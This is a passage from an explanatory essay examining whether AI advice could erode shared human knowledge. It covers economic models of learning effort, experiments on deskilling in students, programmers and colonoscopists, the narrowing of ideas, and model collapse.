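Halving effort does little harm even at an elasticity of 5, because a community that knows a lot still has good reason to learn. But at that elasticity, the long-run stock of knowledge shrinks to about 0.6 as the immediate cut in effort approaches 88%, and a slightly larger cut takes it to zero. Someone watching the stock decline as AI improved would have little warning of this final drop. Large cuts are also easier to cause when the elasticity is high. A 37% fall in the reward cuts effort by 90% at an elasticity of 5, while the same cut takes a 54% fall at an elasticity of 3.

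An elasticity of 4 is high. Studies of individual workers usually find that hours of work respond to pay with an elasticity well below 1. But learning is easier to give up than a job, and programmers quickly abandoned Stack Overflow once they had another source of answers. Acemoglu and colleagues expect a lower elasticity where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medicine does with its years of compulsory training.

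The threshold also depends on how a person's contribution to general knowledge changes with their effort. The basic model assumes that halving effort halves the contribution. An extension lets the contribution fall faster or slower. If it is proportional to the square of effort, an elasticity above 2 is enough for a trap. This might describe programmers who still work out some bugs for themselves but no longer write up the solutions. If it is proportional to the square root of effort, the trap requires an elasticity above 8.

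Even when the elasticity is below 4 and there is no trap, more accurate advice lowers the long-run stock of shared knowledge, which tends to zero as accuracy increases without limit. The elasticity mainly determines whether the loss is self-reinforcing.

Without a trap, a community that gave up AI advice would recover from any stock of shared knowledge above zero. With a trap, it would recover only if its stock was still above the dividing line that applies without AI. In the example, that line is about 0.003 at an elasticity of 5, and even a community that had stopped learning would take more than 3,000 periods to fall that low. At an elasticity of 8, the line is about 0.4, and the same community would cross it in 22 periods. So in the model, the loss is irreversible in practice only if the elasticity of effort is far above the threshold of 4.

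### Deliberately worse advice

In the model, more accurate AI can make people worse off, even though each of them is right to use it. At first, better advice helps decisions more than the loss of shared knowledge hurts them. But as the advice gets better, it has less room to improve, and each further loss of shared knowledge does more harm because less of it remains. Past a certain accuracy, further improvement lowers long-run welfare. Where a trap exists, people close to the collapse threshold end up knowing less even about their own cases, because their own learning falls by more than the advice improves.

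MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses the term "sweet spot" for the accuracy of AI advice that is best for long-run welfare. For some values of the model's parameters, that accuracy is zero, so any AI advice lowers long-run welfare.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator could add random errors to AI advice, which they call garbling. Where the trap is a danger, the regulator first suppresses AI advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock of general knowledge recovers. In the second phase, it allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. A community with plenty of general knowledge can skip the first phase. The policy can't restore the knowledge of a community that has already fallen below the no-AI dividing line.

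The case for this policy is weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so temporary harm counts for nothing. A ten-year ban on AI diagnosis that caused many deaths would score as well as one that caused none. A regulator would also need to set the cap very carefully. In very large communities where the trap exists, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues present this as a reason to keep a safe distance from the threshold, but a regulator who overestimated the threshold by a quarter could cause the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent.

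Kallel and El Louadi think the proposal is politically infeasible in any case. No company wants to make its product worse, and one that did so alone would lose customers to competitors. An international agreement would have to define accuracy, which has many dimensions, and check compliance across countries. They see more hope in warnings like those on medicines and in rules for particular professions, some of which already restrict how members may give advice.

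In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer expects whole industries to resist reform. Finance, marketing and online platforms make money by turning information about individuals into predictions, while checking and replicating other people's findings pays badly. The United States is unusually specialised in such industries, so it would have much to lose from reform. If the remedy is infeasible, the model still stands, and premise 4, that institutions do not correct the trend in time, becomes more likely.

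The model also supports helping people pool what they learn, which is a much more attractive policy. Suppose AI has halved the flow of learning in two separate medical communities, leaving each with a flow of 2.5. If they merged their records, each could again draw on a flow of 5, and the larger stock of shared knowledge would encourage people to learn more. Better pooling always raises long-run welfare in the model, so a government could support open archives and professional networks without knowing the elasticity or the collapse threshold.

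But pooling can't keep up with AI indefinitely, because the collapse threshold rises only with the logarithm of the community's size. With an elasticity of 5, each further unit of AI precision eventually requires a community about twelve times as large. A network of a thousand doctors could grow twelvefold only a few times before it needed more doctors than exist. AI might also improve pooling, for example by finding and translating obscure case reports, but it would have to do so at the same rapid rate to stop the stock of shared knowledge from eventually vanishing.

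### Experts who keep learning anyway

The model assumes that everyone is alike and learns in order to handle their own case. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include experienced people whose main work is to maintain and pass on knowledge, such as a retired surgeon who edits a textbook. AI advice about individual cases gives such people no reason to stop. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who can no longer have children but still provide for the young. In evolutionary anthropology, this role helps explain why humans live so long.

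In the model, these experts would add general knowledge at a steady rate, regardless of what novices do. Even a small inflow removes the trap, because a small stock takes very little new knowledge to maintain. In the example, an inflow of 0.5 from experts, a tenth of the original learning, would mean the stock never settles below 2. An inflow of 0.1, a fiftieth of the original learning, would hold it at about 0.95.

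Even if the objection is right, shared knowledge would still decline, because everyone else would learn less as advice improved. The objection also depends on a steady supply of experts, and as with the radiologists in the previous section, too few people may train to replace those who retire. Robbins proposes permanent posts for senior practitioners, who would check AI output and correct the systems that produce it. Those posts would give existing experts a role, but hospitals would still need a way to train new ones.

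### An elasticity that nobody has measured

Whether the trap exists depends on the effort elasticity, and Kallel and El Louadi pointed out in July 2026 that Acemoglu and colleagues had not estimated it. They expect it to vary widely across fields, because professional norms and legal duties sustain learning in some, such as medicine and law. Effort may fall much more sharply in jobs where nobody checks whether people understand their work. If so, knowledge could be at risk of collapse in some fields and only decline in others.

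Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and recording how much each team contributes to public repositories and documentation. This would be worth doing, but it would not show whether the elasticity is above 4. That threshold concerns how effort responds to the reward for learning, while their version of the elasticity measures how effort responds to the accuracy of AI. If an assistant halved a team's contributions, the elasticity would be 1 if the reward for learning had also halved, but 5 if the reward had fallen by only 13%. Researchers would therefore have to measure the reward as well, and Kallel and El Louadi accept that their design would not recover the elasticity in the original model.

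Kallel and El Louadi also describe a feedback loop in which AI advice gets worse as general knowledge decays, because AI systems draw on that knowledge. They consider this the theory's most distinctive prediction. It is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, who hold the accuracy of advice constant. Adding the feedback might even make collapse less likely, since worse advice would give people a reason to start learning again.

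### AI that adds to general knowledge

The most serious objection is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to every biologist. They say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI contributes nothing to this knowledge.

An extension in the original paper partly addresses this. It adds a fixed inflow of AI-generated data to the flow of human learning. The paper notes that AI can create real novelty where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. As with the inflow from Robbins's experts, the stock of knowledge can no longer settle at zero, but more accurate advice still discourages human learning and lowers the stock.

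The result in the extension depends on the AI's contribution to general knowledge staying fixed while its advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi let the contribution grow along with the accuracy of advice, and the stock can then rise overall. If AI supplied a flow of 5 in the example, the stock would hold at 5 even if no human learned anything. If it supplied 20, the stock would rise to about 7.3. Premise 2 would then fail for these fields, at least as the model measures knowledge. The stock is the precision of the available estimate, a measure that doesn't separate knowledge people worked out from knowledge they received from a machine.

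AI could also make each hour of human effort more useful to others. Kallel and El Louadi imagine an assistant that helps a doctor turn an unusual case into a publishable report. Doctors might then work through fewer cases but share more of what they learned. The stock of shared knowledge would rise or fall depending on which effect is larger, and that can't be determined from the model without data.

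Another weakness is the assumption that knowing one's own case is worth nothing without general knowledge. If it were worth even a little, people would still have some reason to learn when shared knowledge was at zero, and their effort would produce some general knowledge again. Shared knowledge therefore gets stuck at zero only under this extreme assumption. Without the assumption, better advice would still reduce the reward for learning, so shared knowledge would still decline and could end up very low.

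| Change to the basic model | Is zero still a trap? | Does better advice still lower the stock? |
|---|---|---|
| Effort elasticity is below 4 | No | Yes |
| Some experts go on contributing regardless of AI | No | Yes |
| Knowing one's own case has some value by itself | No | Yes |
| AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge | No | Yes |
| AI adds more general knowledge as its advice improves | No | Not if it adds more than people stop producing |
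| AI improves pooling as its advice improves | Yes, if the elasticity is above 4, but it is easier to avoid | Not if pooling improves fast enough |

The trap is therefore much easier to avoid than the decline. Several modest, realistic changes eliminate the trap, but the decline stops only if AI adds enough more to general knowledge, or helps people share it enough more, as its advice improves.

### One AI system or many

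Pooling could itself go wrong if it ran through AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a separate model, in which people do not choose how hard to learn. Everyone starts with one imperfect observation of the same fact and gets no further evidence. They then repeatedly revise their beliefs by averaging those of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. The ideal result would be the plain average of all the original observations, but the group gives too much weight to people with many listeners.

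In this model, an AI system takes a weighted average of what people currently believe, combines it with its own earlier answers and sends the result back to everyone. People move towards that answer, and the system then trains on beliefs it has influenced. This resembles model collapse, in which an AI model gets worse when it is trained on the output of earlier models.

In a hypothetical town where people mostly talk to their own group, the majority community is twice the size of the minority, so its observations deserve two thirds of the weight. If both groups rely on the AI equally and more than 80% of its training weight falls on the majority, the town's beliefs end up further from the ideal average than they would have been without AI. The error grows as the town becomes more segregated. Favouring the minority instead doesn't reliably fix this. When people rely on AI only lightly, favouring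 the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm when segregation is very low or very high.

The main result is that if the system updates quickly, practically no choice of training weights improves learning across the whole range of plausible societies, whereas such weights exist if it updates slowly enough. This standard is demanding because the same weights have to work for every level of segregation in the range and every pattern of reliance on AI. A fast system could still help a particular society, especially if its designers knew that society well. The proof also assumes that the range includes extreme segregation. For the town in the example, it must extend to cases where people are more than forty times as likely to have a link with a member of their own group as with an outsider.

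Acemoglu and colleagues then compare a single global system with several local ones, such as newspapers, professional bodies or specialised AI models. Each local system covers one topic and draws only on people with first-hand knowledge of it. One might use hospital staff's knowledge of local health, and another factory workers' knowledge of local jobs. Local systems improve learning on every topic compared with having no system. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global system applies the same weights to every topic. Weights that favour hospital staff, for example, help with questions about health but hurt with questions about jobs.

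In the model, the local systems have an advantage because each starts with the right sources. The global system uses the same weights for every topic, which a real one might not do. The result would not apply to a large AI model that gave more weight to doctors on medicine and to engineers on bridges. The finding that fast retraining can amplify a system's own earlier errors does not depend on this comparison. It gives some reason to prefer pooling knowledge through journals and open archives, where readers can trace a claim to the person who observed it, over pooling it through a single chatbot that keeps learning from text it helped to write.

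## Whether people lose skills and stop sharing what they learn

Experiments give good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does the thinking for them. There is much less evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have, and nobody has shown that shared knowledge is shrinking. Premise 1 therefore has much better support than premise 2.

### Learning something new

The largest experiment took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without notes or laptops. The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some students had just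 their textbooks and notes. Others used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group used a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and offered hints without giving the answer.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without AI, or about five percentage points below an average mark of 32%. The tutor group did about as well as the students who had practiced without AI.

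Bastani and colleagues think students in the chatbot group did poorly on the exam mainly because they had copied answers without working through the practice problems. Their most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?" It answered that question correctly only about half the time, but most of its mistakes were errors of logic, and students did not do significantly worse on exam problems when it had often made such errors on the matching practice problem. The students also didn't notice that they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they used the chatbot.

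The tutor's results are encouraging because a few instructions to the chatbot removed almost all of the harm, but the tutor more than doubled practice scores without raising exam scores. Better evidence that AI can teach comes from *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people. People who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against about 2% for those who received no help, and the hints worked about as well as ones written by human tutors. The two experiments are compatible because the Turkish students without AI still had textbooks and notes. AI help can clearly be better than no help, but whether it is better than a book is less clear. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), users of a purpose-built learning system gained about half a standard deviation more than users of a plain AI assistant, but that comparison does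 not include people who learned without AI.

Adults who learn on the job can have the same problem as the students. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, they scored about four points lower, a gap Shen and Tamkin put at 17%.

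The gap was widest on questions about debugging (working out why a program fails). Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, while those with AI typically ran into one. This gap is worrying because people need debugging skills to check code that AI has written.

Scores varied widely within the AI group. Twelve people asked the assistant for explanations, some of them while also having it write code, and the average scores for their styles of use ranged from 65% to 86%. Another twelve relied on it to write or repair their code, and the averages for their styles ranged from 24% to 39%. The four who delegated everything from the start finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes compared with about 23 for the programmers without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so some of the difference in scores may reflect who was keener to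 learn. They also had little reason to care about Trio, which they did not need for their jobs.

Both experiments tested people shortly after they had learned the material. In *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts*, alexbaxter1 describes a randomised trial by Barcaui with a longer delay. Students who had studied with ChatGPT did significantly worse on a surprise test 45 days later than students who had studied traditionally, so the loss can last at least several weeks.

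A better-known study, by Kosmyna and others at MIT, is much weaker evidence. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. As *Cognitive Debt* recounts, the ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and this persisted when they went back to writing alone. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the sample was small and that neuroscientists dispute whether weaker connectivity means impaired thinking. Weaker connectivity could also mean that the writers were putting in less effort.

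### Skills people already have

The main evidence that people who trained before AI can still lose skills by using it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, on days when the system was off, the figure was 22.4% of 648.

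The study compares two periods without a control group, so something else may have changed between them. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections from other researchers. They point out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The second objection is only partly convincing, because adenomas per examination did drop, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most for preventing cancer, did not change.

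The speed of the fall is also hard to explain as lost skill. These doctors had practised for 28 years on average and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study counted 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor, though the doctors may have done others that weren't counted. A doctor seems unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma after so few. If the effect is real, it is more plausible that the doctors got used to the prompts and looked less carefully without them. That would still be bad for patients, but people can recover their attention much faster than a lost skill.

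A longer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors between 2021 and 2025, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The table compares the two studies' results, though the measures differ slightly because the Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

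| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After losing it, they did no better or worse than they had at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Using AI had apparently neither improved nor harmed their own skills. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, so their results are uncertain.

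The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp barely changed, with the estimate ranging from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian results therefore count against a decline that large, but there could still be a smaller one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, also describes the evidence as reassuring. None of this work covers an entire career, and the skills of doctors who have always had AI may develop quite differently.

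Some skills probably fade faster than others. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a model of forgetting to cases from several fields and estimates rates that differ by a factor of about 25, from pilots' skills, which fade slowest, to knowledge learned for exams, which fades fastest. The rates are rough, since the model assumes the disputed Polish result is correct, but their order is plausible. The order suggests that AI is more dangerous to people who are still learning than to those with years of practice.

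### Accepting wrong answers

People can also fail to use skills they still have. Shaw and Nave (2026) call uncritical acceptance of what an AI system says "cognitive surrender". In their experiments, they secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. According to the summary in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), participants who consulted the assistant when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither payment for correct answers nor time pressure eliminated the effect.

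Following an AI's wrong answer does not necessarily show poor judgement, because even a generally reliable adviser is sometimes wrong and checking every answer would waste a lot of time. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore tested people with an AI model that was almost always wrong. They asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let some of them consult the model. Participants could also decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

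In the fourth experiment, paying people ten cents for each correct answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one helped a little. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. People without AI got 27% right under the same terms. The results show that having an answer on the screen makes people much less willing to admit that they don't know, which is a problem for anyone whose job is to check AI's work. The experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions it would get wrong.

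*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tracked people's habits over three surveys. The share of participants who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% in the first survey to 65% in the last. Confidence in checking answers to complex problems was only 59% in the final survey. The paper calls this deskilling, but confidence is a poor measure of skill. A person who has learned how often AI makes subtle mistakes might well become less confident but better at checking.

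### Training successors

A profession can lose knowledge even if its experts keep their skills, because newcomers may not learn from them. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models how people pass on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that they can't fully write down. An example is an investment banker's sense that a standard financial model doesn't suit a particular deal. Novices acquire such knowledge by doing routine work beside an expert. In one study Ide cites, young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

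In the model, each generation has as many novices as experts. An expert needs a fixed number of novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't, and each novice works for one expert and becomes as skilled as that expert. If an expert needs four novices, the best quarter of experts take on all the novices, so everyone in the next generation has learned from that quarter.

Now suppose AI takes over half of this routine work, so that each expert needs only two novices. The best half of experts can then run projects, and output rises at once. Every novice still has a job, but half of them learn from the second-best quarter of experts. When these novices become experts, they pass on what they learned, so the best methods spread more slowly.

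The size of the slowdown depends on how rare outstanding experts are. Skills in the model settle into a Pareto distribution, the lopsided pattern also seen in very high incomes. In the basic version, skills grow each generation by a factor of n^(1/α), where n is the number of novices per expert and α is higher when outstanding experts are rarer. If α is 2, cutting n from four to two reduces growth from 100% to 41% per generation. Growth would stop only if each expert needed just one novice. Ide's model therefore supports the part of premise 2 about the ability to add to shared knowledge, but it does not predict a collapse.

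Novices would benefit from paying the best experts to train them, but they have no savings, and no bank will lend against a skill that it can't verify or repossess. They can offer only their labour in return, and AI makes that labour less valuable, which gives experts less reason to train them. Training could instead increase if AI saved experts so much supervision time that the best of them could run more projects and take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic case better, but notes that direct evidence is scarce.

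Employment figures offer only indirect evidence. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy or other causes may be responsible.

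In Ide's model, the harm comes from novices moving to weaker mentors, which can happen without a fall in employment. Even a clear fall in youth employment would therefore not show whether this harm is occurring. There are anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but existing employment studies don't follow young workers to their next employer. Researchers would need to find out who trained these workers and how skilled they became.

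### Public knowledge and private chats

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that Stack Overflow posts fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, which remains the clearest evidence that people share less of what they learn. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern, with new and popular articles losing more readers and edits if they resembled what ChatGPT could write.

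These studies can show that AI reduced public activity, but not what happened to the knowledge. Suppose a programmer who would once have posted a question about a database error asks an AI assistant instead. There is one fewer public question, whether or not any knowledge is lost. If the programmer pastes in the fix without understanding it, some understanding is lost. If they understand it and explain it on their company's internal wiki, the knowledge is still shared, but not publicly. If the question was so simple that the manual already answered it, almost nothing is lost.

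To tell these cases apart, Kallel and El Louadi propose that researchers either obtain data from private channels or track several public sites at once to see whether contributors have moved between them. They also recommend counting people who stop contributing separately from those who contribute less, because they think the first group matters more for a collapse and an average could hide it.

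AI may also free people to do harder work that others can use. Customer-service agents in one experiment resolved about 15% more problems with an AI assistant. Kallel and El Louadi warn against assuming that the effort people save disappears. They say that if researchers found people systematically putting it into work that adds to public knowledge, the mechanism of Acemoglu and colleagues "would fail outright". The rising share of advanced questions on Stack Overflow suggests they might be doing this, but the number of such questions has probably fallen. Most productivity studies measure how much time people save but not how they use it.

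Studies of AI use have a related limitation, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the "stock–formation gap". AI companies' records cover enormous numbers of people, but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people acquire new skills, but only in small groups. A company's records might therefore show its programmers becoming more productive every month even if its newest recruits were learning very little.

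### Earlier alarms about tools

People have long worried about new tools for thinking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Kallel and El Louadi note that printing, the telephone and the internet raised similar fears, and that calculators did not destroy mathematics. They think this record should lower our initial estimate of how likely AI is to be different, which seems right.

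But some of the alarms were partly correct. Few people today can recite a long epic from memory. *Cognitive Debt* cites research finding that people who have used satellite navigation more tend to have slightly worse spatial memory, with a correlation of about −0.2. People lost some skill in these cases, but society gained far more because writing, printing and digital maps made knowledge easier to store and pass on. The historical record is therefore a better argument against premise 2 than against premise 1.

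AI may differ from these tools in two ways. First, it can take over the reasoning itself, as Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with calculators suggested. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept this difference but blame careless delegation and think better design could prevent much of the damage. Second, a book shares its author's knowledge with many readers, while a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person. This second difference is easier to fix, since a company could publish its chatbot's useful answers if users agreed.

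### Measuring how far effort falls

None of these experiments measures the effort elasticity, which is how strongly learning responds to its reward. In the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a knowledge trap can occur only if this elasticity exceeds 4. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask AI for help, and the researchers randomly varied the price of that help. This is useful because it shows how the use of AI responds to its price, but a direct test of the elasticity would have to vary the reward for learning.

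For example, a company could give its staff an AI assistant for six months and promise a bonus for passing a test without it. Researchers would randomly assign the size of each person's bonus and record how long each person spent learning. If doubling the bonus doubled that time, the elasticity would be 1. At an elasticity of 4, doubling the bonus would lead people to spend sixteen times as long, which is hard to imagine for anyone already making a serious effort.

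The experiment's estimate would still be too low. People also learn because they are curious or hope for promotion, so doubling the bonus would less than double their total reward. Researchers would have to measure those other motives or make the bonus large enough to outweigh them. They would also need to record what people wrote down for others, because the threshold depends on how quickly those contributions fall as effort falls.

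To test whether people lose skill, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a checking tool to teams in random order, planting errors in their work and measuring how many they can find without the tool. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive extra training to see whether it prevented a decline. It would be useful to add a bonus for each error found. If the teams' performance recovered as soon as the bonus was offered, they would have kept their skills and merely stopped trying.

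## Whether AI narrows what is studied and thought

People could keep learning and sharing as much as before but study a smaller range of things, because they all consult similar AI systems. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, calls this "knowledge collapse". Acemoglu and colleagues later used that term differently, so "narrowing" is clearer. In an example of Peterson's reported by The Decoder, someone asks an AI assistant what causes inflation and it answers "monetary policy". The answer is reasonable, but a student who hears no other won't learn that economists disagree.

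Narrowing matters for premise 2 because a field might add to its knowledge every year while losing some of its ability to come up with different ideas.

### Cheap access to the centre

Suppose the ideas on some question form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with popular ideas near the middle and rare ones far out on either side. Suppose also that an AI system passes on only the ideas within one standard deviation of the middle, which is about 68% of them. Someone who sees only these ideas and fits a new bell curve to them gets a standard deviation of 0.54. If the next AI system learns from the new curve and again cuts it off at one standard deviation, the standard deviation falls to 0.29. Ideas at least two units from the middle fall from 4.6% of the original curve to about 0.02% after a single round.

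If half of the data in each round comes from the original curve, the decline stops quickly and the spread settles near 0.76. If only a tenth does, the spread settles near 0.37. So even a modest supply of ideas from the original range prevents a total collapse, but it doesn't restore the full variety.

People, unlike AI models, can choose where they get their ideas, and Peterson built a simulation to test whether this would protect them from a narrowing of ideas. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people can draw from the whole range of ideas, make an AI-assisted draw, or do nothing. Drawing from the whole range takes more effort, as when a historian spends a month in an archive. The AI-assisted draw takes less, but it leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre. The simulation combines the latest 100 draws into a public belief and gives people a larger reward if their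 draw moves that belief closer to the truth. Rare ideas therefore bring large rewards when everyone else has neglected them.

Peterson measures the gap between public belief and the truth on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap at all. With AI no cheaper than traditional research, the gap after nine generations was 0.09. When AI was 20% cheaper it was 0.22, and when AI was half price it was 0.40. (Peterson describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is about 4.4 times.)

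The rewards for rare ideas didn't prevent the narrowing because people in the simulation judge the value of each kind of research from earlier rounds. If they update slowly, they keep choosing the discounted kind long after the full-price kind has become the better deal, but if they update quickly, they can offset a fairly large discount. The narrowing was also minor when the AI left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the centre. An AI system that also mentions the less popular schools of economics would therefore do much less harm.

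The most important assumption is that a new generation arrives every ten rounds and treats the public's current beliefs as the full range of ideas. When Peterson removed this feature, the rare ideas still thinned out, but the loss didn't get worse over time. Whether narrowing compounds therefore depends on whether students mistake what they are taught for everything there is. Universities, libraries and professors who disagree with one another make this mistake less likely, but it has happened. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Peterson suggests that astronomers might have reconsidered the idea sooner if his works had not fallen into neglect. Peterson also notes that a "generation" could be very short. A reader might ask AI to summarise an article that another AI system wrote from encyclopedia entries edited with AI, and each step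 could lose more of the rare ideas.

Peterson calls the bell curve a metaphor and did not estimate the model's numbers from data. The model also defines "truth" as the full range of ideas, which suits open questions, such as what makes a good life, but fits settled ones poorly, since an assistant that never mentions the flat-Earth theory has not moved anyone away from the truth.

### AI models trained on AI output

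Something similar can happen to AI models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies models that each learn from text or images the previous one produced. In early model collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. In late model collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and often hardly varies.

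When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare items can disappear even without a deliberate cut-off, because any finite sample is likely to miss some of them and the next model can't learn what its training data doesn't contain. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each model is a bell curve fitted to a fixed number of samples from the one before, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. They also repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

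*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is not, because developers don't throw away their old data each time they train a new model. The paper compares replacing the old data with the latest model's output in each round and adding that output to the old data. The experiments used language models trained on children's stories, a model of the shapes of drug molecules, and a model that generates faces. Replacing the data made every type of model worse. When the data accumulated, the language models did as well as before or better, and the molecule model stayed about the same.

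They also proved the result for a simple statistical model. If each round's data replace the previous data, every round adds as much error as the first, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the second round adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from the first round.

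This protection works well against random errors, which point in different directions, but less well if AI always leaves out the same kind of thing. The table shows the spread of the earlier bell curve, which AI cuts off at one standard deviation, when each round uses only AI output, when half the data is fresh, and when people keep all the data from every round.

| Round | Only AI output | Half fresh data | All data kept |
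|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Keeping all the data greatly slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it, because the original data become a shrinking share of the total. After 100 rounds the spread is about 0.2. The face experiment gave a somewhat similar result. With accumulated data, the generated faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details like glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation is enough to prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases in which a model collapses very quickly despite it.

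Whether a model collapses also depends on where its AI-made training data come from. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model relies only on stable sources.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments. The group argues that the popular fear that AI-made text on the internet will make future models useless rests on unrealistic assumptions, such as the deletion of all earlier data. This seems right, and AI models have kept improving. But the group also expects that some rare data "will be lost", though it is unclear how much or how quickly. Their criticism therefore rebuts the prediction that AI will break down, but does little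 to weaken Peterson's worry about rare ideas.

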